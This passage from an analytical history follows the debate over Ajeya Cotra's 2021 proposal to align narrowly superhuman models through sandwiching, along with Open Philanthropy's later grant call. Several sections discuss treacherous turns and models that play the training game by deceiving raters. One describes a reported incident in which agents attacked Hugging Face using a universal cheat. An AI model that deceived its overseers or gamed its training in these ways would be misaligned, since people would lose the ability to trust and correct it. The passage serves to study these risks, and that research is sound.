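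Krueger then made a better argument, which treated the two approaches as complementary. He said that a good machine-learning paper often starts with an intuition, demonstrates it in a simple formal model and only then tries it on real data. If researchers skip the middle step and get a good result at scale, they can't be sure that their intuition explains it, because so many other things might. He thought this had happened often in deep learning. The summarisation experiment is a fair illustration, because its gains could have come from the comparisons or from more and better human work. The search for a lasting solution requires learning why a method works, which looks hard to do without the middle step.

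The last genre was mainstream machine-learning safety, chiefly interpretability (working out what happens inside a network) and robustness (making models behave reliably on unusual inputs). Researchers in this genre often used fairly large networks but paid no special attention to models that know more than their overseers. Because these researchers had many different motivations, a newcomer worried about catastrophe could struggle to find the relevant problems, or a mentor who cared about them. Yudkowsky said the summarisation work and Cotra's proposal both seemed much closer to this genre than to gridworlds.

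### Room for more people

Cotra said the work's potential to grow was perhaps its most important advantage. Every large model can be aligned to many fuzzy tasks, and the machine-learning industry kept producing larger models. She suggested that the work could absorb a constant share of all machine-learning activity, such as 1% or 5%, and so grow with the industry. She estimated that total effort on AI came to tens of billions of dollars a year, and other alignment research to tens of millions. Even 1% of the total would have been several times what alignment research was getting.

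Cotra also thought it was possible to find people to do this work. Conceptual research needs rare taste or inspiration, and much mainstream safety work is mathematically dense. Aligning existing models mostly takes software engineering, dealing with contractors and common sense, so one lead researcher with good judgment could direct several others. She guessed that a strong generalist with a software background could retrain in six to twelve months. The bottleneck was that only a few organisations offered such jobs.

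A new field can also become more valuable to join as more people enter it, at least for a while. When hardly anybody works in an area, newcomers have no mentors, experienced researchers have nobody to hire, and neither group has an audience that can act on its results. Cotra thought empirical alignment work was still at that stage in 2021, so she expected each additional person to make the next one more useful.

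The growth was slow to take the form she wanted. About 20 months later, a reviewer wrote under *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* that not much sandwiching work had followed, though plenty of people were using RLHF to make language models do various things. The reviewer's explanation was that handicapping a model's capabilities to gain deeper understanding doesn't catch on as easily. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, put the number of alignment researchers of every kind at about 300 worldwide, outnumbered roughly 300 to 1. This doesn't refute the claim that the work could absorb many people, but that capacity evidently wasn't enough to attract them.

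### Stopping bad behaviour

Some people thought researchers should concentrate on preventing specific harms, such as lies, racist slurs or confident misclassifications. The long-term aim is to avoid a large catastrophe, so avoiding small ones looks like the natural short-term version. It is also easier to recognise as safety work.

Cotra wanted to see both kinds of work but was, if anything, less excited about reliability. It can involve rules that people can easily check, such as never using a slur. She expected the problems most like the long-term one to show up when researchers push a model towards excellent or superhuman performance, where checking is hard. She also denied that reliability was more neglected. It had a larger academic field, and companies have less room to avoid it. They can avoid output that is hard to check by picking tasks that available experts can judge, but customers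 will still demand a reliable product.

Her remaining reason was that many people worked on reliability out of concern about fairness or autonomous weapons, which she guessed would make it harder to build a distinct culture around long-term risk. That may be true, but it doesn't affect which experiments researchers would learn more from.

### Hubinger's case for working on honesty directly

Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at MIRI, read the draft in early March and agreed that it pointed at a very important problem, which he saw as how to get a model to tell people everything it knows. Christiano had written about a related property, which he called "ascription universality". Hubinger wanted researchers to work on this problem directly. He feared that most of the effort in getting GPT-3 to give good medical advice would go into engineering specific to medicine, whereas he thought researchers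 who focused only on getting truthful answers could test many techniques quickly.

Cotra replied that she cared about usefulness only as a sign that researchers had picked a hard enough problem. She said they should skip the work of turning a model into a product, and that a model that answered many questions well and honestly would pass her test. Hubinger asked for a project that was not really about honest answers, and Cotra gave two. In one, non-programmers could supervise a model that writes code. In the other, poor writers or people who don't speak the language could give feedback on a model's mystery stories.

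She then raised a problem with his slogan. If funders ask researchers to make GPT-3 honest, many will correct errors that people can already spot, and nobody will learn to supervise a model with more knowledge than they have. Hubinger said he hadn't considered this and was now more convinced that her proposal was a good idea.

He still objected that know-how and better assistants were fairly likely to arrive by default, so he saw the search for a lasting solution as the main reason to do the work. Cotra answered that a lasting solution was also fairly likely to arrive by default, and that in each case the benefit of the work was to make it arrive sooner. She guessed that without a push from people worried about long-term risk, the work would start a couple of years later and less of it would get done.

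Hubinger compared the choice to AI research on Go, where trying general methods teaches people a lot about AI and adding Go-specific tricks teaches them very little. He expected the same of alignment, and worried that naming a task would encourage task-specific tricks. Cotra agreed about general methods. When she offered the summarisation paper as an example of what she meant, he said it was a good example of what he meant too, and that perhaps they agreed. Their remaining dispute was mostly about wording, though he still expected her pitch to produce "a lot of useless product engineering".

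The exchange prompted Cotra to add a section to the post on why researchers should not just test an existing long-term proposal, using Christiano's as her example. She argued that few people understood his ideas well enough to design a good experiment around them, that few funders or reviewers could judge the result, and that the ideas might look quite different within a year or two. In a footnote, she called honest question-answering the most plausible rival pitch but objected that it would leave out projects such as the one with non-programmers and code.

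### Yudkowsky's case for looking inside

Yudkowsky started from the same example as Cotra and saw a different problem. GPT-3 contained a lot of medical knowledge, but nobody could locate it in the network or make the network apply it. He was more hopeful about trying to find and use that knowledge than about training the model to give better answers without examining its internals. RLHF takes the second approach, since the people giving feedback see only the model's output.

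He regarded sandwiching as a separate and in some ways more ambitious project, because it requires a system to do better than the people training it. It interested him as a test of whether a model fools people. Researchers could have easily fooled people supervise the model's training, then have people who are harder to fool check the result. He warned that a method could pass this check and still fail on a far more capable system.

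Hubinger also wanted more research on seeing inside language models. He and Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, explained that it could improve training by letting the people who give feedback see how a model reasons and reward right answers reached for the right reasons. A medical model that recommends a drug because it has picked up on the symptoms would then score higher than one that recommends it because the question resembles an advertisement. Cotra said Hubinger's point about better training made her more positive about the idea, but she was wary of training against tools for seeing inside a model, since the model might end up only appearing to reason well when inspected with them. Hubinger thought that risk was manageable as long as the model was not trying to deceive anyone.

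Cotra never adopted "transparency" as her slogan because it made her think of methods that examine a network much as neuroscientists examine a brain, and she doubted that those methods would work when a model uses concepts people don't have. The MIRI side suggested "understandability" and "legibility" instead, but none of the terms quite convinced her, and she wanted to publish.

Yudkowsky had more effect on how Cotra presented the work. He told her that 19 out of 20 bright ideas in machine learning don't work especially well, so a call for research should state a problem precisely and leave the solution open. Her draft leaned towards one solution, training on human feedback. Cotra agreed with nearly all of this. She had already rewritten her opening question to put less weight on feedback, and she added a passage presenting her recipe for projects as only one option. At his prompting, she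 also corrected the draft's claim that Go posed no real alignment problem, to say only that it posed no outer alignment problem.

### Where researchers stood in March 2021

Cotra described her colleagues' views from conversations and hedged much of what she wrote. The warmest support came from people who already did alignment research on large neural networks. They knew the work best but had also already chosen it, and many considered it the best work they personally could do. They also tended to like a looser version, in which researchers just try to make models helpful without restrictions such as sandwiching. Supporters in the comments were also already doing this kind of work. One person from OpenAI called the proposal a new favourite post and said that OpenAI was doing similar work, largely thanks to Christiano. A commenter from Ought, an organisation building a research assistant on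 top of GPT-3, said the post described exactly what Ought was doing.

Christiano had spent several years at OpenAI working on aligning existing models and still thought the work was important. He had moved to conceptual research, which he considered a better use of his own time, but he ranked aligning existing models among the best kinds of alignment research that many people could do. Shah called it a strong baseline, meaning good work for anyone without a special insight to pursue. Shah believed he had such an insight, though he wrote that he might well take on a project of this kind within two years. Cotra had the impression that other conceptual researchers were on average somewhat less keen on the work than Christiano.

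She misjudged MIRI's views in her draft, which said that most researchers there probably found this work very unpromising or even harmful, and that MIRI considered virtually all outside research close to useless. Yudkowsky objected that this was not especially fair. He wrote that every year or two he checked whether the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had all the resources he could use, or reminded Open Philanthropy that he wished it could spend a billion dollars on Olah's kind of research.

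Cotra apologised and wrote a new summary of Yudkowsky's position, which he endorsed. She described it as "cautious relative optimism" about something in this general area, compared with other alignment work outside MIRI, and wrote that he would put more emphasis on transparency and interpretability. The published post referred instead to the understandability of a model's answers and decisions, which was closer to MIRI's vocabulary. Yudkowsky also told Cotra that if a proposal in this area looked as good as the summarisation work and Open Philanthropy did not fund it, he would start emailing other funders or possibly have MIRI pay for it.

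## The objection that success would not carry over to stronger models

Yudkowsky was willing to help pay for this research, but he doubted a method that worked on GPT-3 would still work on a system capable of real damage. Other readers had similar doubts for their own reasons. These doubts matter most for the lasting solution Cotra hoped for, because it would have to work on models far more capable than any researchers had tested it on.

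### Output that only looks good

John Wentworth set inner alignment aside and asked how the proposal would fail even so. He thought people would most likely end up with a model whose output looked good to its supervisors and wasn't. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Training on human feedback rewards whatever the people giving it approve of.
2. On a hard enough task, people approve of some bad outputs, because they can't see what is wrong or don't think to ask.
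3. A more capable model is better at finding outputs that people approve of, including the bad ones.
4. So if human approval is also the only measure of success, researchers will get failures they can't see and count them as successes.

Wentworth called such projects "completely and totally doomed", at best useless and at worst harmful. He also expected them to produce the most impressive demonstrations and perhaps attract investors, because output optimised to look good to raters would also look good to investors.

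His illustration comes from an earlier post, *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*. He asks GPT-N, some future successor to GPT-3, to design a cheap fusion generator that he can build in his garage. The generator works, he shares the plans online, and the world soon has cheap, clean power. But the design is also easy to turn into a bomb. He would have learned this from GPT-N if he had thought to ask, and other people will eventually work it out for themselves.

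GPT-N answers every question truthfully in this story, so the honest question-answering that Hubinger wanted would not have prevented the disaster. The disaster happens because the user doesn't understand what he wants in enough detail to ask for it. Sandwiching would probably catch this mistake, because a physicist checking a layperson's generator would think of bombs, but it would not catch a danger that no physicist knows to ask about.

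One forum writer proposed that the system keep talking to the user until it was confident that he understood and approved of the consequences for society. Another option is a system that works out what the user values and acts on that. Either might have worked in this case, but somebody still has to train the system to recognise which consequences matter and to judge whether it has mentioned enough of them. That is another fuzzy task where people can approve of a bad answer.

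A commenter called Razied rejected the premise that people are so easy to fool, at least in some fields, because checking a solution is often far easier than finding one. Razied doubted that a model could come up with a room-temperature superconductor that looked right to people and didn't work, but was more worried about biology and certainly about social problems. This is a good point about superconductors, since somebody can make the material and measure its resistance. But the fusion generator passes that kind of test too. Easy checking helps with the questions people know to ask, and a task with a decisive laboratory test is not very fuzzy in Cotra's sense.

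### Wentworth's prediction

Wentworth exempted sandwiching from his verdict because the experts judge whether it has worked. He still saw an 80% chance that nobody could solve it in a way that generalises across subjects without major conceptual progress on outer alignment. He thought people should try anyway, since the failures might lead to some of that progress. He wrote that if he believed he had a general method, it would probably go to the top of his own agenda.

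Cotra agreed that the problem might need conceptual progress, and thought that attempts to solve it could supply some, including algorithms. She thought a method that turned poor supervision into good supervision would impress machine-learning researchers more than plain human feedback would. Wentworth replied that looking impressive is much easier than solving a hard problem, so if nobody solves this one, the impressive results will come from people who have avoided it. Cotra answered that nobody should assume the problem would go unsolved, because people had put little effort into it so far and it could turn out to be anything from pretty easy to very hard.

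Wentworth thought people had been trying for centuries to get expert-quality work when the person overseeing it isn't an expert. For example, when a business owner hires a lawyer to help draw up a contract, she has a rough idea of what she wants but doesn't know the law, and the lawyer doesn't know what she wants. The owner is like the non-expert overseer, and the lawyer is like GPT-3. Wentworth expected their contract to be much worse than one written by a business owner with legal expertise, which is the expert standard here. He had seen the same problem between product designers who can't code and their engineers, and between well-meaning mortgage salesmen and customers who know their own lives but nothing about mortgages.

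The analogy shows that goodwill isn't enough, since the lawyer is on the owner's side throughout. It is weaker evidence about AI models, because the owner can't have twenty copies of her lawyer check one another's drafts or retrain him on her reactions to a thousand contracts. If she could, she might get a much better contract, but the retraining might also make him extremely good at writing contracts that she likes, whether or not they serve her interests.

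Rohin Shah's reply relied on one of these differences. A business owner who could study the relevant law for a year might do as well as the expert. That is usually impractical, but Shah hoped to get the same benefit from AI through iterated amplification. Wentworth objected that amplification adds people but doesn't give anyone more time. Shah admitted that he had been speaking loosely and said he hoped instead that a team of 2^100 copies of the business owner, about a million trillion trillion, might draft a contract as good as the expert's.

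Wentworth saw no reason to expect many people thinking briefly to match one person thinking at length. Cotra gave the example of choosing where to buy a house. There might be hundreds of possible cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, and dozens of things to check in each neighbourhood, such as safety and price. One person with enough time could check everything. Many copies of that person could also share the work, with each copy checking one thing in one neighbourhood. Other copies would combine those reports into a verdict on each neighbourhood, and others would compare neighbourhoods in pairs until one was left.

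So Wentworth said the hope assumes that problems factor, meaning that people can split them into parts small enough to handle. Cotra agreed. In particular, people would have to be able to split up the question "How good is the AI's proposed action?"

House-hunting is easy to divide into smaller tasks, because a report on crime in one neighbourhood makes sense by itself. Reviewing a contract looks harder to divide, because a clause about late delivery may be harmless unless another clause, forty pages later, lets the supplier decide what counts as delivery. Someone who knows no law and sees only one of the clauses has no reason to look for the other.

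Christiano, who invented HCH, wrote that if all goes well, people can think of it as a human thinking for a long time, but he added, "We don't know if all will go well." He said people tend to presume that somebody who thought for 10,000 years would still be aligned with what they want, but this isn't guaranteed for HCH or for an actual 10,000-year-old. Shah said the argument for safety needs only the weaker claim that a large team of copies of a non-expert could together be as capable as an expert. Wentworth thought this claim made more sense.

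Researchers could test that claim fairly directly by dividing the job of judging a contract among people with no legal training, comparing their combined verdict with that of lawyers, and then using the same procedure on code and medical advice. Success with contracts alone would not refute Wentworth, because his prediction was about a general method, but success in several unrelated subjects would count heavily against him. Even then, he could describe the successful method as the major conceptual progress he had in mind, because he set no deadline and did not define the term.

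### Conditions that nobody wrote down

Yudkowsky objected to Cotra's assumption that methods proven in sandwiching would probably keep working once a model passed the best human. He commented that this kind of thought needs very careful hedging "on pain of undignified planetary extinction". He didn't consider the experiments useless, but he worried that researchers might announce that a method scales without mentioning the conditions that made it work.

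His reasoning starts from the fact that an experiment tests a method only under the conditions of that experiment. Some of those conditions hold because the model is weak or because people are using it in a limited way. If a stronger model breaks them, the earlier success is no guide to what happens next. His comments on the draft mention several such conditions:

- **The model cannot model human psychology in detail.** A model that can't predict what will convince a particular rater will mislead her only by accident, or by repeating something that happened to work on raters before.
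- **The training applies only a little optimisation.** OpenAI's summaries got better with light training against a reward model and then much worse with heavy training against the same one.
- **Training and use look alike.** A medical model may face the same sort of questions in use as it did in training. A system smarter than people could change the world around it so much that its training no longer resembles the situations it meets.
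- **The model does not anticipate the expert check.** If it did, it could give the experts good answers and go on fooling everybody else.

Yudkowsky wanted researchers to list about five such conditions whenever they reported a success. Charlie Steiner also worried about moving from text to action, because the best systems for acting in the real world might rely on reinforcement learning, which he considered a different problem from getting good advice out of a text predictor. They would also need to behave sensibly in situations unlike those in their training, and with many times the computing power.

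Cotra could answer that she had claimed only a small step, from just below the best human to just above. That answer is weaker than it seems, because a model might surpass the best humans at some skills before others. It might learn what reassures patients long before it surpasses the best doctors at medicine. Yudkowsky hoped for the opposite order, in which AI becomes superhuman at engineering while it is still worse than people at modelling and manipulating humans. Cotra agreed in a footnote that this could be really good, since people might use such a system to reduce the danger from other AI projects without first learning to supervise every kind of superhuman model.

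One commenter feared that Cotra's proposal would be counterproductive. Training on people's reactions puts pressure on a model to understand people, which makes deceiving them easier and more worthwhile. The commenter was unsure how much weight to give this risk, but it seems to apply to almost any method that learns from human ratings, including the ones Cotra wanted researchers to improve.

Researchers can test how much most items on the list matter without waiting for a dangerous system. They can train for much longer on the same feedback, or test the method on questions unlike the ones it was developed on. They can also tell the model that doctors will review some of its answers but not others, and see whether the two sets differ in quality. Detailed knowledge of human psychology is harder to produce for an experiment, so testing that item may have to wait for better models. A method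 that passed all these tests would deserve more trust than one that had worked once under easier conditions, although Yudkowsky ended his list with "And so on and so on" and so did not present it as complete.

### Treachery

Cotra herself raised the objection of a treacherous turn, the extreme case of a model that anticipates its examiners. If a model has its own aims and understands that it is in training, its best way to survive until it can pursue those aims is to behave helpfully, so its good behaviour in training is weak evidence of what it will do later. Only a model with a broad understanding of the world and its own situation could do this. Getting better medical advice out of GPT-3 might therefore teach people nothing about the problem before it was too late to learn.

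Cotra conceded much of this. She was very uncertain how relevant the work would be to treachery, and she called it a weakness that her suggested projects were not aimed at uncovering or correcting it. But she argued that the alternatives were hardly better. Only part of the conceptual research was aimed at a lasting solution to treachery, and nobody knew whether it would succeed. Work on gridworlds and mainstream safety mostly wasn't aimed at one. She acknowledged in a footnote that a pessimist could accept all this and conclude that her proposal was doomed, along with every other approach that doesn't address treachery directly.

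She also thought that treachery accounted for only part of the risk, and that a significant share came from more ordinary causes, such as training signals that reward the wrong thing and avoidable human mistakes. Practice on existing models seemed well suited to addressing those causes. Even if the work never led to a lasting solution, people would still have gained know-how and better assistants.

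Her more hopeful argument was that "mini-treachery" would probably appear before the full-blown kind. Researchers who had learned how neural networks tend to generalise might be able to identify tasks where mini-treachery was especially likely, and study it there. Even if their fixes failed on stronger models, theorists could still learn from the examples what they needed to explain. She thought this approach more promising than producing even smaller cases in gridworlds.

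This plan needs a decent interval between models that are useful enough to study and models that can seriously betray people. The commenter magfrump guessed that if some generation of GPT became useful in a narrow field, the ability to carry out a treacherous turn in that field would arrive at least three generations later. Magfrump reasoned that each extra skill, such as manipulating people, should multiply the complexity a model needs. Alignment practice would then be very safe, and worth doing quickly before it became dangerous. If the interval were only one generation, researchers might miss the last chance to check.

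Abram Demski replied that nobody had shown the simplest, smallest or fastest program for a task to be free of hidden goals. magfrump had found a formal result that seemed reassuring, but Demski pointed out that it supports the opposite conclusion. The result concerns circuits, which are fixed networks of simple operations. If the fastest solution to some natural tasks itself runs machine learning, and on one of those tasks the learning produces deceptive behaviour, then there is a natural task for which the smallest possible circuit also behaves deceptively. Under those assumptions, the result rules out a general guarantee that small solutions are safe, though it doesn't show how common such tasks are. Demski also doubted that skills multiply in complexity, since networks often reuse what they learned for one task on another. magfrump largely conceded this.

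Yudkowsky suggested that some insight into a system's internal thinking would at least give people a couple of warning signs. A system should need more ability to hide its thoughts from instruments than to deceive people through words and actions, so these signs would stay reliable for longer than ordinary testing. He expected people in an arms race to ignore them and press ahead.

It is hard to say what evidence could settle this. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom predicted that getting AI systems to behave as people want would become easier right up until the treacherous turn, when a system that had seemed cooperative becomes strong enough to act against them. If so, optimists and pessimists both expect a run of well-behaved models, and seeing one shouldn't change many minds. Small cases of treachery would be more informative, especially if researchers found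 a way to remove them and the same method then worked on a larger model that couldn't detect that it was being tested. Finding no small cases would be ambiguous, because the models might be honest, too weak to deceive, or good at hiding their deception.

### When neither side is wrong

Steiner's objection that sandwiching doesn't suit moral questions would apply even to a model with no hidden aims. As he put it, "Ask 3 human experts and you'll get 4 opinions." Two groups can want different things without either being mistaken, and in that case a method that moves one group's model towards the other group's answers doesn't correct anything.

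Steiner took his abortion example a step further. Suppose the workers giving feedback mostly oppose abortion and the experts mostly support abortion rights. Researchers develop a procedure that turns the workers' feedback into the experts' answers. They then apply it to the experts' own feedback, and the resulting model answers that infanticide should be legal. Steiner asked whether the experts may object at that point, or must accept this as the model performing at its best. People also have preferences about their own preferences, and about how to resolve their inconsistencies. He saw few parallels to this in medicine and thought researchers still lacked some of the concepts they would need.

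Wentworth thought such disagreements were not very important for safety, because most of what people value is too obvious for them to think of as a moral question. For example, they want a fusion generator that can't also be used as a bomb, and they don't want a machine to kill everyone as a side effect of making paperclips. Wentworth argued that if an advanced AI is trying to work out how much of one's income to give to charity, people have already mostly won. He thought aligning AI to one person chosen at random would probably go reasonably well and would avert nearly all the risk of extinction.

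Steiner accepted that an AI preoccupied with such dilemmas would probably be a good sign, but warned that it would stop being one if researchers aimed for it, and that training a language model to discuss ethics would not be enough to make AI safe. Wentworth agreed but didn't see how this was relevant to his point.

Wentworth's answer seems sufficient if the only goal is to avoid extinction. Steiner's objection hardly matters for a test on medical advice or code, but it matters more for the systems that ultimately worried Cotra. She told Hubinger that people would eventually want models that try to run companies and countries the way people want, and such models would constantly make contested choices. Her suggestion of giving experts and non-experts the same help could show how far the problem extends. If the two groups' judgments converge as the help improves, most of the original difference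 was error. If they still disagree when both understand the facts, sandwiching provides no standard for that question.

### Cotra's 2022 warning and her optimism about sandwiching

In July 2022 Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, made a much gloomier case. She considered a company that trains one powerful network on a wide range of tasks, from software to forecasting, using reinforcement learning on human feedback and other measures of performance. She argued that AI systems are more likely than not to take over from humanity if three assumptions hold:

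- Companies race to build the most powerful models they can, without pausing before the models become dangerous.
- This kind of training, on a large enough scale, produces models that can advance science and technology by themselves.
- Companies work hard on everyday safety but take only the most basic and obvious steps against a takeover.

Cotra found the assumption about training plausible. She adopted the other two to show what would happen without special precautions, and said she was not claiming they were true.

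Cotra made the argument through a story about a company, Magma, and its model, Alex. By the end of training, Alex can plan creatively and understands that it is a machine-learning model, how Magma trains it, and how its trainers think. The people rating Alex make systematic mistakes, so complete honesty doesn't always earn the highest reward. Training therefore pushes Alex to appear safe at all times and to deceive people when that earns more reward. Cotra called this "playing the training game."

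The damage is limited as long as Alex stays in the laboratory. Then Magma puts many copies to work on research in the outside world, and people understand less and less of what the copies are doing. At some point, taking control becomes a better way for Alex to get reward, or almost anything else it might want, than pleasing the people who give the reward. If people catch an early attempt and penalise it, they may only teach Alex to be more patient.

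The story is deliberately simple, and Cotra expected real development to be slower and messier, though she put the chance of transformative AI within ten years at more than 5%. She also thought a company might not notice the danger, because human feedback and obvious precautions seemed to her enough to fix the faults that make a model unsellable, such as prejudiced speech or a tendency to delete a customer's code. A company could take safety seriously, fix all of those faults and still end up with a model like Alex.

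A reader asked Cotra whether she had given up on her 2021 proposal. She replied that she was still fairly optimistic about sandwiching. She had deliberately considered naive strategies in the 2022 argument, but she thought careful versions of amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling could make a significant difference, and that researchers could test them through sandwiching. In debate, models argue opposing sides in front of a human judge. In recursive reward modelling, people use models they have already trained to help evaluate the next one.

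The two positions are compatible because a sandwiching experiment starts with naive feedback, which is what the non-experts provide before anyone helps them. Cotra's 2022 argument describes what happens when training relies on that feedback alone, and sandwiching tests whether some form of help improves on it. Training rewards Alex for deception because the raters make mistakes. If assistants or decomposition removed those mistakes, training would no longer reward Alex for exploiting them.

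However, the story also implies that sandwiching results can't be trusted once a model can play the training game. Alex passes every safety test in the laboratory, and it would presumably recognise a panel of experts and behave well for them too. Researchers would therefore have to develop their methods on models that can't yet do this and then rely on those methods for models that can. Yudkowsky had warned about the same step the year before.

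In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Holden Karnofsky discussed what more careful developers could do. He borrowed Cotra's analogy of an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child has no references and must rely on an interview or work trial that he or she designs. Some applicants want to help, some will say whatever pleases the child, and some are after the money. Karnofsky compared safety research on weak models to studying human medicine using only mice, because researchers can't use models that can't yet deceive people to test whether a method prevents deception.

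One of Karnofsky's hopes resembles the help Cotra had in mind for non-experts. The child could have the applicants criticise one another, and would then need to verify only basic facts to pick the best. This works only if the applicants don't conspire, which the child would struggle to check. Karnofsky had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%.

Cotra's team at Open Philanthropy later invited proposals for benchmarks of how well AI agents perform difficult real-world tasks, and for studies and forecasts of what language models would soon be able to do. Researchers need this information to judge whether a model is still weak enough for a sandwiching result to mean much. She more recently summarised an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, into the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI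 platform Hugging Face. The investigators found that the agents had developed a universal cheat. That is much closer to the training game than anything GPT-3 did, although cheating doesn't by itself show that the agents were hiding long-term aims from their overseers.

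## The 2021 call for proposals, the grants of 2022 and the projects linked to them

In March 2021 Cotra wrote that Open Philanthropy was not seeking grant applications for this kind of work. Less than eight months later the organisation was inviting them, and Cotra had written one of the documents describing the research it wanted.

### From a personal view to a grant round

A reader of the March post asked why Open Philanthropy was unsure about research that already looked like a standard way to make progress on alignment. Cotra replied that Open Philanthropy didn't know how actively promoting this work compared with other uses of its time and money. She also doubted that the work was standard, since conceptual research, gridworlds and mainstream safety seemed to have received far more money and researchers' time.

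Rohin Shah suspected that the reader had conflated two questions. A funder might happily pay a capable researcher who shares its worries and wants to do this work, but still hesitate to advertise a grant round to machine-learning researchers who may not share those worries. Shah guessed that Cotra's uncertainty was about the grant round. Open Philanthropy later ran one. Cotra had said that the discussion of her post would inform the decision, but that doesn't show how much it did.

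In August 2021 Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal of Open Philanthropy posted an incomplete draft of the call on the Alignment Forum and asked for comments. Beckstead had commented on drafts of Cotra's post. He and Bergal were willing to change almost anything except the list of research directions. One reader asked whether a later call would cover safety research that applies equally well to systems not based on deep learning. Open Philanthropy replied that the call was an experiment and that it didn't yet know whether there would be more.

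The final version, Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, appeared in October 2021. Anyone could apply, including people with no institutional affiliation, for up to $1 million over at most two years. Applicants had to submit a description of two to five pages and explain how their results would make AI systems less likely to take power from people. Open Philanthropy extended the original deadline of 10 January 2022 by a week. Successful applicants would have to send it a three-page progress report every six months.

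Cotra had written in March that this work was possible mostly in industry laboratories, because they had the large models. By October OpenAI was selling access to fine-tuning for its larger models, and Open Philanthropy offered in its call to pay for that access. A university researcher could then try training GPT-3 on laypeople's feedback without working at OpenAI.

### Four failures and four directions

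Beckstead and Bergal started from the idea of training advanced AI systems on rewards from human evaluators, and described four ways it could go wrong:

- **Inadequate human feedback.** The system's behaviour is too complex for people to evaluate, or evaluating it takes too long.
- **Deceiving human evaluators.** The system has acquired bad aims and understands people well, so it deliberately does things that look good and aren't.
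- **Competent misgeneralisation.** The feedback is good and the system behaves well in training, but in a new situation it skilfully pursues something else, like the agent that heads for red objects instead of the door.
- **Deceptive misgeneralisation.** The system behaves well throughout training so that people will deploy it, and pursues its real aims afterwards. This is a treacherous turn.

They then invited proposals in four research directions: measuring and forecasting risks (such as models exploiting flaws in their rewards), techniques for enhancing human feedback, interpretability, and truthful and honest AI. "Truthful" here means avoiding false statements, and "honest" means accurately reporting what the system believes.

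The list included the work on honesty and on how models work internally that Hubinger and Yudkowsky had favoured in March, so nobody had to choose a single slogan. But the honesty direction also allowed the kind of project Cotra had warned Hubinger about. Researchers could propose to make a model more truthful on questions whose answers people can easily check, while keeping its performance on standard benchmarks.

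Cotra's proposal became the call's direction on human feedback. Beckstead and Bergal meant this direction to address only inadequate feedback, a narrower aim than finding or testing a lasting solution to alignment. That aim also fits Cotra's admission that the projects she suggested were not designed to uncover treachery.

### Cotra's description of the feedback direction

The argument in March had been mostly about practice, but Cotra's *Techniques for enhancing human feedback* began with the danger of training powerful models on simple measures of success, such as quarterly profits. For a capable enough model, the easiest way to raise profits might be to steal, to manipulate whoever keeps the accounts, or to gain control of the regulators. In the extreme case, it would tamper with the instruments that record its success and disempower the people who rely on them.

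Training a model on human ratings is safer than training it on profits, because people can mark down a plan that involves obvious theft and reward the model for explaining why its plan is good. But Cotra thought a clever model could still enter into financial contracts so complicated that nobody realises they amount to theft. If the raters reject everything they don't understand, they avoid the theft but lose most of the benefit of a model that understands more than they do. Somebody else will then train a more profitable model on profits. So the raters need to be able to judge such contracts, and Cotra wanted projects that would develop and test ways of helping them do so.

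She gave four examples of questions to study. Two of them, on explaining an unfamiliar subject and translating an unfamiliar language, came almost directly from the March post.

Another concerned a model that acts in a virtual environment which the raters can see only in part, or whose workings they don't understand. For example, a simulated robot tidying a house could earn good ratings by pushing everything into the bedroom if the raters see only the living room. The researchers built the house and can look in the bedroom themselves, so they can measure how wrong the ratings are without hiring experts, as they would have to for medical advice.

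The remaining question was what happens when a model trains on both a measured outcome and human ratings. Cotra's example was a negotiation game in which the model earns reward for getting the most money. Lying helps it do this, and raters penalise lies but can't always spot them. The model might learn to stop lying, or to tell only the lies that raters miss. This is close to the situation she later described in her story about Alex, although the negotiating model could learn the same behaviour without understanding its own training.

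### Four strategies for better feedback

Three of the four strategies Cotra suggested resemble the help for non-experts that she had proposed in March: helper models, decomposition, and automated checks that discard judgments likely to be wrong or give more weight to those likely to be right.

Automated checks should work well against carelessness. If one in ten raters clicks at random, comparing answers will expose them. The checks are less promising when everybody makes the same mistake. If laypeople all find a confident but wrong diagnosis convincing, they will agree with one another, and a check based on agreement will give their shared error more weight.

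The new strategy was to vary how long people think. Researchers would collect ratings made after one minute, ten minutes and an hour, train a model on them in that order, and test whether its answers satisfy people who have thought for much longer, such as five hours. For example, someone rating a legal answer might like its clear tone after one minute. After ten minutes she might notice that it never mentions a deadline, and after an hour that the deadline has passed. If the model learns how her opinions change as she thinks longer, it might produce answers that would satisfy her after five hours.

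This resembles a commenter's suggestion in March that researchers give competent people too little time instead of looking for non-experts. Using the same people for both the training signal and the standard keeps costs down, but they are a weaker check than experts. A layperson who thinks about her symptoms for five hours may only become more confident in a wrong answer, and a model that predicted her answer perfectly would be wrong too.

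### What survived from the March post

Cotra wrote that Open Philanthropy was especially interested in three kinds of proposal. The first would fine-tune GPT-3 or another large language model. The second would have non-expert raters evaluate tasks that need expertise, such as legal or medical advice, programming and physics. The third would systematically study how performance changes as people put more labour into feedback, with different ways of improving that feedback.

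Cotra kept sandwiching's interest in non-expert raters, but instead of a comparison with experts she asked only for improvement over "naive human feedback". She didn't use the word "sandwiching" or require researchers to keep experts' knowledge out of the training. In the invented medical example, a method that took laypeople from 55% acceptable answers to 60% would satisfy her request, even though it closes only a sixth of the gap to the doctors' standard. A researcher could also report that improvement without finding out what the doctors' standard was.

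She may have had good reasons to relax the design. Experts are expensive, and in March she had been unsure whether models were good enough to give non-experts meaningful help. A looser request would also attract people who had never read the forum. But it makes results from different projects hard to compare, because the size of an improvement over naive feedback depends heavily on how naive the feedback was.

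The interest in labour, on the other hand, made the scalability step of her March recipe measurable. Suppose unaided raters need a thousand hours to bring a model to a certain standard, and raters with a helper model need a hundred. The helper saves time, but if doubling the hours barely improves either model, it has not made feedback good enough for harder tasks. Plotting performance against hours would show whether a helper does both.

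Cotra also left out her March tests of whether the finished model is useful and whether the researchers made it bigger. She dropped one of her four kinds of help, having models explain their behaviour in simpler terms, although the call had separate directions for work on interpretability and honesty.

### The awards of April 2022

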